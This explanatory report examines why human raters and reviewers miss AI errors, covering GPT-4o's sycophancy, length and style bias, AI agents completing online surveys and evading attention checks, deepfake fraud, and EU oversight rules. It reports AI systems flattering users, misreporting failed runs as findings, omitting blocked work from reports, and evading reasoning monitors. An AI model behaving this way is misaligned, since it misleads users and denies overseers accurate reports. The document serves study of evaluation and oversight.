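In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

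The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and says that users' memory settings may have contributed in some cases. The episode is therefore consistent with the argument about preference training but is not a controlled test of it.

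OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

The user trial was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users give more thumbs-up ratings to agreeable answers, a model that has learned to agree will do better in a trial that counts those ratings. The expert testers were a more independent check because they judged the model against OpenAI's written description of how it should behave. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

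OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It caught the error quickly in part because excessive flattery is easy to notice across many conversations. An invented statistic or a program that fails on unusual inputs, like those in Wen and colleagues' experiment, could go unnoticed for much longer. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releasing a model and block a release over behavioural concerns even when user trials look good.

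### Correcting the reward

Developers can try to remove a known bias from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. If the wrong answer in the worked example is the one that agrees with the user, the penalty is 0.6 points, the gap between the two scores. Both answers then keep their 50% share, so training doesn't improve the model. Subtracting all 1.6 points that the wrong answer gets from its appeal would raise the correct answer's share to 88% at β = 0.5.

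Either correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. Agreement can be implicit, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their penalty in a full training run, but they cite an experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when researchers used it in picking the best of several responses. Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler method. They added a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored, and the model's choices became less sycophantic.

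Rewarding correctness directly avoids the problem more completely. When Wen and colleagues repeated their training with the true answers as the reward, accuracy improved, and people missed the model's remaining errors far less often. Developers can use this kind of reward for mathematical proofs that a computer can check and for programs with thorough tests, so raters' errors are much less of a concern there. They are more of a concern for advice, summaries and other work whose correctness can't be checked automatically.

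An automatic check with large gaps can still be as easy to exploit as a hurried rater. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment also used automatic tests, but only the two simplest for each problem, and training on those produced programs that looked right but failed on cases the tests didn't cover.

Raters with more time or expertise can also narrow the gap between appeal and quality. Hosking and colleagues' careful checking found factual errors that crowdworkers had missed, and groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading questions. But the task-specific reward model, which led to the largest rise in mistaken judgments, had also learned from people who had no time limit. A reward model may copy careful ratings imperfectly, and training may produce persuasive arguments unlike any the original raters saw. Developers would also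 need careful raters to check the trained model's new answers.

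## Human evaluation: persuasive answers and answers not written by people

Developers also use human ratings to compare a finished model with other models or with professionals. These comparisons are unreliable if people rate how convincing an answer is instead of how good it is, or if some of the supposedly human answers or ratings come from AI systems.

### Longer explanations, more trust

Length alone can make an answer more believable. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a language model had answered a question correctly. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, but not the probability the model had internally assigned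 to its answer.

In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Participants scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Under the usual assumptions, that is a d′ of about 0.35 for people and 1.0 for the models. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

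In the second experiment, the models gave each answer with a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement of certainty such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words and its short ones 34. Participants trusted answers with long explanations most and those with no explanation least. Long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, since the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers varied the statements of certainty without regard to whether the answer was right.

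Participants trusted "I am sure" more than "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, to simulate what would happen if it always did. People's confidence then tracked the models' accuracy better. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. Participants followed the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

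The experiment probably exaggerates how much people overrate these models in everyday use. The researchers picked questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so a participant who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have seemed to overrate them. The choice of questions does not explain the effect of length, because the same questions appeared with explanations of every length. But most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and a rater with the knowledge or time to check an answer has less reason to judge it by its length.

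Shekar and colleagues found a similar problem with medical advice in a 2025 experiment published in the journal NEJM AI. They asked 300 people without medical expertise to evaluate answers to health questions. Doctors on an online platform had written some of the answers. A language model had written the rest, and physicians had sorted those into accurate and inaccurate answers. Participants could not reliably tell the AI answers from the doctors'. They judged the inaccurate AI answers to be about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them, so their blind ratings would have ranked a model that gave bad advice about equal to a doctor.

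### Adjusting votes for style

Leaderboards that rank models by public vote have the same weakness, because most voters see an answer only briefly and few have the expertise to check it. Chatbot Arena, whose votes also serve as preference data, ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula. In 2024 its operators added the style of the answers to that formula:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

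Style here means an answer's length and its use of headings, lists and bold text. Each feature has its own γ, which measures how strongly voters favour it. A statistical model uses all the votes to estimate the γ values and the strength of every AI model together, and the adjusted leaderboard ranks the AI models by strength alone. In the earlier formula for a rater's score, u = q + b·s, this amounts to estimating b and subtracting b·s.

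Length influenced votes far more than formatting did. The adjustment lowered the rank of GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models, and raised that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

A perfect adjustment would remove exactly what appeal adds to a score, as in the earlier worked example. But the operators have to estimate γ from votes, and longer answers often contain more useful information. If voters choose long answers partly for that information, the adjustment penalises a model for being thorough.

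The adjustment also covers only features that software can count, so a confident tone, agreement with the voter or an invented statistic would still win votes. The adjusted ranking estimates which model people would prefer if the answers had the same length and formatting. This is more informative than the raw ranking, but it still measures preference.

### Graders who do the same work

People who do a job themselves know which mistakes to look for, so researchers at Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, tested models on their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing a graphic and planning a research project, which the researchers graded by the standards they apply to employees. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65%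 of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision.

One of GPT-6 Astra's errors shows why expertise matters. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output length limit too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A researcher who runs such experiments would suspect the setup, but someone who judged the write-up by how interesting and well argued it was might have given it credit for the finding.

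In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that their predecessors had been close on both measures, with equal scores on Epoch's tasks and index scores of 166 and 164.

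Benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade, but Hong and colleagues found that models did worst on open-ended tasks that require judgment. Two models with the same index score could therefore perform differently at work. But with only about 11 tasks, a 17-point gap amounts to fewer than two tasks, so a few results could account for much of it. The comparison is also with benchmarks rather than ratings from ordinary people, so it does not show that the public would have missed the difference.

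OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) applies expert judgment more widely, to tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. It found that the quality of the best models' work was approaching that of industry experts. This is compatible with Epoch's less favourable verdict, because a report can be nearly as good as a professional's overall and still contain an error that makes it unusable.

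Expert grading is expensive, so OpenAI also trained an automated grader. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the researchers "do not consider it a full substitute for industry expert graders".

### When the people are not people

Researchers who pay people for their judgments may receive answers written by AI. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website for small paid tasks, to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) cites a later survey in which 34.3% of a sample from Prolific admitted to using AI for open-ended questions. In a pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*,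 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. This suggests that some of them used AI, but people also copy text for other reasons, such as translating a question.

If AI systems wrote some of the "human" answers that a model's answers are compared with, the measured difference between human and AI work shrinks. If they wrote 40% of the "human" answers, a true difference of ten points would appear as six.

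AI systems can also replace human raters, and the effect on the results depends on how the systems' preferences differ from people's. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, swapping the author labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and AI models' choices by 34.3. If 40% of the human participants had secretly used such models to do the task, the researchers would have measured a shift of about 22 points and reported it as a human bias.

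Westwood showed that an AI agent can complete a whole survey on its own. The agent used OpenAI's o4-mini and a single prompt of about 500 words. It received an invented age, income, education and home state, and stored its answers to keep later ones consistent. It also imitated human reading times and mouse movements, and typed its answers key by key with plausible mistakes and corrections.

The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions that survey designers include to catch careless or automated respondents. One item told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. When asked for state capitals, it got 95.5% right when posing as a person with a postgraduate degree and 30% right when posing as someone who had not finished high school. According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*,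 researchers had until recently expected open-ended questions to expose automated answers easily.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that this evidence does not justify talk of an existential threat. They distinguish people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey when a person gives them the link, and agents that operate on a survey platform without a person involved. Westwood showed that an agent can fill in a survey, but not that it could open an account on a platform such as Prolific, build up a credible history and avoid the platform's own checks. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, so others cannot test the results. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound, because an agent's ability to pass a survey is little evidence of how many agents are taking surveys.

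### Why human screening cannot repair the data

One response would be to have people read the answers and remove any that look AI-generated. To work out how many answers are synthetic from the share that people flag, a researcher needs to know two error rates. Sensitivity, in this section only, means the share of AI items that judges flag as AI, not d′. Specificity is the share of human items that they correctly leave unflagged. Since judges flag some items of each kind,

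flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

which rearranges to

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In Miller and colleagues' face experiment, participants flagged 34.1% of the AI faces and 48.9% of the real ones as AI, so sensitivity was 0.341 and specificity 0.511. Judges like these would flag 48.9% of a collection with no synthetic faces and 34.1% of one with only synthetic faces. The flagged share falls as the share of synthetic faces rises, so anyone who took a monthly drop in flags as a sign that the collection contained fewer synthetic faces would be wrong.

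The formula can correct for the reversal. If judges flag 41.5% of a collection, the estimate is (0.415 − 0.489) / (−0.148), or 50%. But dividing by a number as small as −0.148 multiplies any random error in the flagged share by almost seven, and its variance by about 46. With 1,000 faces, each judged once, the estimate of 50% would have a margin of error of about ±21 percentage points. A perfect test would have a margin of three points with the same number of faces, and the human judges would need about 44,000 faces to match it.

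Collecting more judgments does not help if the assumed error rates are wrong. If judges would flag 44% of the real faces in this collection rather than 48.9%, the same flagged share of 41.5% would mean that only about a quarter of the faces were synthetic. Such a difference is quite possible, because error rates depend on what else people see, as Lavan and colleagues found with voices. A researcher who does not know how many synthetic items a collection contains, or how good they are, can hardly assume that error rates from another collection apply.

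Even with an accurate estimate, a researcher would not know which items to remove. If half of a collection were synthetic and the researcher discarded every face that judges flagged as synthetic, 65.9% of the synthetic faces would remain but only 51.1% of the real ones, so the synthetic share would rise from 50% to 56%. Keeping only the flagged faces would lower the synthetic share to 41% but discard more than half of the real faces.

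Text is usually no easier to judge. Jakesch and colleagues' participants suspected unselected AI profiles and human ones equally often, so the share they flagged would be almost the same whatever the proportion of AI profiles. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites an experiment in which only 40.45% of AI-generated texts were recognised, and warns that manual checks may not be enough. That figure cannot be used in the formula on its own, because the formula also requires the rate at which human texts were suspected.

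### Tests of behaviour

The correction works well with a better test. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 ways of detecting AI agents. They first gave their survey to 211 people in person, so they knew these respondents were human. They also ran AI agents through it, including commercial ones and several that independent experts had built to escape detection.

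Five tests caught many of the agents while flagging fewer than 2% of the people, and none required anyone to judge whether an answer sounded human. The best one checked for unnatural typing, such as an unusually even rhythm or too few keystrokes. Another used questions that an AI system can answer but most people can't. Others used instructions hidden in transparent text, which a person would not see but an agent would read and might follow.

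Only 2.4% of the people in the room failed at least one of the five tests, while every agent that ran on a simple prompt failed at least one. The denominator of the formula is then 0.976, which leaves the variance almost unchanged. The table applies the correction to the seven platforms. Its last column assumes that the tests catch only two thirds of agents, the rate at which they caught the commercial agent ChatGPT Atlas when a person assisted it.

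| Platform | Failed a test | AI share if tests catch all agents | AI share if they catch two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 6.0% | 4% | 6% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 6% | 10% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 9% | 13% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 10% | 15% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 12% | 19% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 19.6% | 18% | 27% |
| CloudResearch Standard/MTurk | 41.0% | 40% | 60% |

The samples ranged from 76 to 205 respondents, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The failure rate on Prolific did not differ significantly from the rate among the people tested in person. This agrees with a newer analysis, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, which found that chatbots had not yet infiltrated online survey data. Two of the researchers who did that analysis work for Prolific.

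The estimates could be too high. People at home may paste text or look things up, which participants supervised by a research assistant would not do, so the false-alarm rate online is probably above 2.4%. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research that traced apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money.

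These estimates could also be too low, because the formula leaves out agents that the tests never catch. One expert who knew all the tests built such an agent, but it took 22.5 minutes to finish a survey that took people about eight, and it cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone is using agents like it to make money. Their argument depends on the price of running a model, and the financial loss would not deter someone who wanted to influence a result.

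Undetected AI agents can change what a survey finds. When asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 for people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

### AI judges

AI systems can be better than people at telling who wrote something. In the 557 pairs of conversations that Hager and colleagues took from the Turing tests, people picked out the human witness 54.6% of the time, compared with 77.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.9% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5 was also better than people at recognising its own answers to questions about short stories.

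The commercial detector GPTZero labelled 77.4% of the conversations correctly when it judged them one at a time. Half of them were human, so the denominator of the correction would be about 0.55, and dividing by it would multiply the variance by three instead of 46.

Other AI judges were no better than people. Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better than chance, and GPT-3.5 was right only 39.9% of the time (d′ of about −0.36), which is also a reversal. Even GPT-5.5 was right only 57.6% of the time when the AI witness had a persona. An AI judge's error rates can therefore vary as much as a person's, so using the correction requires measuring them on the same kind of text.

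AI systems can favour their own output when they judge quality instead of authorship. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models scored their own summaries higher than other texts that people considered equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own writing, the stronger this preference tended to be. Hong found that, on Epoch's research tasks, models preferred their own output even to better work by people.

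The preference can extend to AI writing in general. In a 2025 PNAS paper, Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between products, academic papers and films based on descriptions written by people or by AI. The models tended to choose the items described by AI, and did so more often than human participants did. This difference suggests that quality does not fully explain the models' preference, though people may also find some of the AI descriptions better.

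Laurito and colleagues' models saw no labels, which may explain why their results seem to conflict with those of Haverals and Martin, whose AI judges strongly favoured passages labelled as human. A model may favour the style of AI writing but mark down anything labelled as AI-written. In Haverals and Martin's second experiment, 14 models judged stories by all 14, and swapping the labels changed their choices by 25.8 percentage points on average, whichever model had written the AI version. In their first experiment, judges who saw no labels chose the AI passage only about half the time, so the preference for AI style does not appear in every task.

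Removing the labels deals with only one of these biases. Using judges from several companies should reduce the advantage that a model gets from judging itself, but not a preference that all the judges share. Measuring a shared preference requires qualified people to grade a sample of work carefully and to do it themselves, so some of the grading may have to take place in person, like the survey that Zhang and colleagues used to measure how often real people fail their tests.

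## Human review of AI outputs in use

Someone who reviews an AI output at work has to decide whether to act on it, for example by paying an invoice or accepting an identity document. The relevance of the experiments on faces, voices and text depends on what the reviewer is checking.

The experimental findings apply most directly when a reviewer must decide who is speaking, or whether a document or image is genuine. Participants in the experiments made the same kind of judgment, but a reviewer, unlike them, usually has no warning that anything might be synthetic.

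The link is weaker for reports by AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. Checking whether such a report is complete means judging its correctness, not whether a human or an AI wrote it. The closest evidence so far is Wen and colleagues' finding that people approved more wrong answers after training had made a model more persuasive. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer may want to know whether that text shows how the model reached its answer. The face experiments provide almost no evidence on this question, but other researchers have tested part of it directly.

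### A video call in Hong Kong

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based design firm, received an email that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. According to KTVZ, an American broadcaster, the employee suspected phishing because the email mentioned a secret transaction. The employee put these doubts aside after joining a video call where the other people looked and sounded like colleagues. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee sent the fraudsters HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, in 15 transfers.

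Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) quotes police as saying that everyone on the call except the employee was an imitation. The fraudsters made the imitations from YouTube video and audio. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, adds that the whole conference was pre-recorded, so nobody on it could respond to the employee. The fraudster gave an instruction, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message.

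In terms of the lens model, the request for secrecy was a valid cue, and the employee correctly took it as a reason to suspect fraud. But the employee gave more weight to a misleading cue, the familiar faces and voices. A police superintendent quoted in The Guardian's *Company worker in Hong Kong pays out £20m in deepfake video call* (2024) also attributed the 15 transfers to how real the people on the call looked.

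Knowing the colleagues may not have helped. In an experiment with celebrities by Kramer et al., the better people knew a face, the more inclined they were to call any image of it real.

The case is not evidence of hyperrealism, because we don't know whether the real colleagues would have seemed less convincing. But fraud can succeed without hyperrealism. In Barrington and colleagues' study, listeners judged only 39% of voice clones to be real, yet at that rate a fraudster who tried ten listeners would have an over 99% chance of convincing at least one. Most attempts presumably fail at a later stage, since someone who believes the voice may still not send money.

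The Hong Kong police recommend asking a caller to turn their head and watching for anything abnormal on the screen. This would have exposed a recording, which cannot follow a request. It would be less useful against software that alters a face live, and the viewer still has to judge by appearance. The police also suggest testing the caller through the content of the conversation, which is harder to defeat by improving the image.

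The police began counting cases involving deepfake technology separately in 2023 and had received only three by the end of May 2024. In the most recent, an employee of a trading company agreed to send nearly HK$4 million after a video conference of almost 30 minutes with a fake chief financial officer.

### Faces on loan applications

In the earliest of the three cases, police suspected a group of stealing people's identities and using a face-swapping program to apply online for loans from finance companies between September 2022 and July 2023. The applications involved HK$200,000, and police arrested nine people. The government did not say in its reply whether employees or software checked the faces, so the case shows how an identity check based on appearance can go wrong, but not whether people were at fault.

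In an online identity check, the checker usually compares the applicant's face with the photograph on an identity document and decides whether a real person is in front of the camera. A face swap is designed to pass the comparison by copying the face of the person whose identity the fraudster has stolen. Even with labelled photographs for comparison, Kramer and colleagues' participants were right only 58% of the time.

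Human reviewers would make poor gatekeepers even if they did somewhat better than chance. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and ten of them use synthetic faces. Reviewers with the error rates of Miller and colleagues' participants would reject about three of the synthetic faces and 484 of the real ones.

The trained super-recognisers in Gray and colleagues' experiment had a d′ of 0.74 when they saw one face at a time. They would reject six of the ten synthetic faces, but also more than a third of the honest applicants, which no lender would accept. To reject only 2% of honest applicants, reviewers with the same d′ would have to be much more cautious about flagging faces, and would catch only about one synthetic face in ten. These figures come from still photographs of invented people, so the rates for live face swaps could be quite different, but the trade-off between missed frauds and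 rejected customers would remain.

### Reports that leave something out

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

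An omission differs from a misread face because the report may contain no sign of it. Suppose a company asks an agent to analyse twelve monthly sales files, and the March file is missing. If the agent writes "sales rose 4% over the year" whether or not it has all the files, that sentence gives no information about whether March is missing. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, the report does not encode the information, so no skill at readout can recover it, and even an experienced reviewer's d′ would be zero.

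Real reports may contain hints of a problem, such as a suspiciously vague description of the data, but fluent writing can remove even those. A polished report gives a reviewer no reason to open the data folder and count the files, as a halting, disorganised one might.

Omissions can also make an agent appear to improve. Suppose obstacles block 50 of 1,000 tasks and the agent mentions 40 of them. The reviewer sees 960 reports with no stated problem. Ten of these, about 1%, omit an obstacle. If a newer agent meets just as many obstacles but mentions only 25, that share rises to 2.6%. But the reviewer sees the number of reported problems fall from 40 to 25 and may conclude that the newer agent is more reliable.

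A template with a field for what the agent could not do might help, as the instructions in Codex did, but the agent still fills it in. To find out whether a file was missing, the reviewer needs a source the agent did not write, such as the folder itself or other software's log of every file the agent opened.

### Reading a model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning looks like a record of how it reached its answer, and some researchers propose monitoring it for safety. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in this text influence later ones.

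The researchers had two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, write out their reasoning on 15 simple arithmetic problems. They then removed one earlier sentence at a time, kept the rest, and had the model write the next sentence again. They used settings that made the model's output repeatable, so any change had to come from the removal. If the new sentence clearly differed in meaning from the original, they counted the removed sentence as an influence on the original. Another language model judged whether the meaning had changed, and the researchers confirmed a sample of 200 judgments by hand.

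Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 multiple-choice questions built from these results. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which had influenced it. Participants also saw how the target would change without the influential sentence. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Participants with a background in science or technology did no better than the others, and neither did frequent AI users. Spending longer on a question made no difference.

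In one example, the problem was about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters". The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." That remark appears empty, but without it the model began to work out something else. Another option restated the numbers in the problem. It seems the more obvious source, but removing it did not change the target, presumably because the numbers were still in the problem itself.

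People did better when the influence of one sentence on another matched the ordinary logic of the text. In a problem about a dance class, people most often answered, correctly, that "Let me calculate 25% of 16" had led to "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4".

Participants also scored much higher on questions about DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than on questions about Qwen-3 (20.9%). The Qwen-3 score is about five standard errors below chance, as measured across participants, so people seem to have been drawn to the wrong sentences in that model's reasoning. But there were only about 25 questions per model, so a few unusually misleading ones could account for the low Qwen-3 score.

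Agreement between readers was a poor sign of accuracy. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but on those questions the most popular choice was right only 40% of the time (42% in the paper's abstract). Having more people review the same text would mostly have confirmed the shared interpretation.

The experiment is a demanding and somewhat unusual test. Deleting a sentence cannot show its importance if the same information appears elsewhere, and a change in the next sentence may not affect the final answer. The models solved all of these problems correctly, so participants never had to find a mistake. A reviewer looking for an open admission, such as a plan to skip a safety check, wouldn't need to know which sentence influenced which. Levy and colleagues' results are therefore a stronger warning against inferring why a model did something from how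 its reasoning reads than against looking for such admissions.

A model's open admission is useful to reviewers only if the model writes it down. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires human oversight of some AI systems and the marking of synthetic content. Its first amendment, a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The table shows when the relevant duties apply under the amended Act.

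| Duty | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Marking synthetic output, Article 50(2) | Systems on the market since 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking synthetic output, Article 50(2) | Systems already on the market before then | 2 December 2026 |
| Disclosing deepfakes and chatbots, other parts of Article 50 | People and companies that use or provide them | 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight, Article 14 | Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
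| Human oversight, Article 14 | High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028 |

The marking duty therefore now covers both older and newer generators. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The extra time for older systems did not apply to the other transparency duties, such as those for people who use AI to make deepfakes, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

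The rules on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and so includes Article 14, which is in section 2. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) states that the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are ready.

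Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

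None of this would have protected the Arup employee. Article 14 covers AI systems an organisation chooses to use, not a video a stranger sends it, and a fraudster will ignore the duty to disclose a deepfake. Many identity checks also fall outside Article 14, because the Act's list of high-risk uses excludes biometric systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

### Overseeing what you cannot see

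On a procedural reading of the Act, an organisation meets its duty if its reviewer has the required training and authority, even if the reviewer cannot see the errors that matter. This has some value, because such a reviewer knows about automation bias and can stop the system when it fails in an obvious way.

The word "effectively" in Article 14 supports a stricter reading, under which overseers must catch errors, not just have the chance to. But the article sets no minimum share of errors they must find, so an organisation could follow the procedure without ever learning whether it works.

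Knowing about automation bias is an especially weak safeguard for someone who can't tell good outputs from bad. A warning makes people more suspicious (a change in response bias) but doesn't necessarily make them better at telling the two apart (sensitivity). For example, Altay and Gilardi found that labeling headlines as AI-generated lowered trust in true and false ones alike.

People who judged language models' answers for Steyvers and colleagues had a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.35. A reviewer with that sensitivity who approves 80% of correct outputs will also approve 69% of wrong ones. If a warning makes the reviewer stricter, and they approve only 60% of correct outputs, they will still approve 46% of wrong ones. Among 1,000 outputs of which 100 are wrong, the stricter reviewer stops 23 more errors but also holds up 180 more correct outputs. This may be worthwhile if someone then checks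 the rejected outputs properly, but it achieves little if they only look at them again.

The Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. A second reviewer helps if each reviewer is usually right and they make different mistakes, but can widen the gap if both accept synthetic faces as real more often than real ones. Suppose that two reviewers with the error rates of Miller and colleagues' participants both had to approve a photograph as genuine, and that their errors were unrelated. They would pass 43% of synthetic faces and 26% of real ones, a wider gap than a single reviewer's 66% and 51%. Confirming a match is a different task from spotting a synthetic face, so this does not predict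 how the EU's rule will perform.

Under Article 50, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Since labels lower readers' opinion of a text, publishers have a reason to prefer review to disclosure. Article 50 itself does not specify how thorough the review must be, and a quick read for style would miss an invented statistic.

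### Checks that do not depend on appearance

Signed provenance records let a reviewer check a file's history instead of judging its appearance. A camera or editing program calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature and recalculate the hash to confirm that the file has not changed since it was signed. A valid signature does not show that the photographed scene was real, because a signing camera also produces a valid record when someone photographs a synthetic face on a screen.

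Many genuine files also have no record, because the device never made one or because a website or screenshot removed it. A missing record is therefore informative only where every genuine file should have one, such as when an insurer accepts photographs of damage only through its own app.

Watermarks are added to synthetic items so that they can be identified later. One method for text uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves at each step, and makes the model slightly favour one half. Readers don't notice this, but software with the key can count the favoured words. In 200 words of unwatermarked text, about 100 would be in the favoured half, and 130 or more would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. In a 20-word message, the same proportion, 13 or more, would occur about once in eight messages. Short texts are therefore hard to identify, and rewording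 a longer one can weaken the mark.

A detected watermark is good evidence that a particular generator produced a text, but it doesn't show whether the text is correct. A missing watermark is only weak evidence that a person wrote the text, because people can run openly available models without adding one. The EU's marking duty should make output from compliant companies easier to recognise, but fraudsters can use tools that leave no mark.

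For payments, the simplest protection is to call the person who supposedly made the request. The Hong Kong police recommend this when a friend or relative asks for money by video or audio. It works only if the call reaches somebody independent of the fraudster. US prosecutors charged three people in November 2026 over a scheme that allegedly stole $129 million by using AI to imitate executives and lawyers. In the alleged scheme, described in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026), a fake chief executive would ask an employee for help with a confidential transaction and tell them to contact a lawyer at a large international firm. The lawyer was also fake and would tell the employee where to wire the money.

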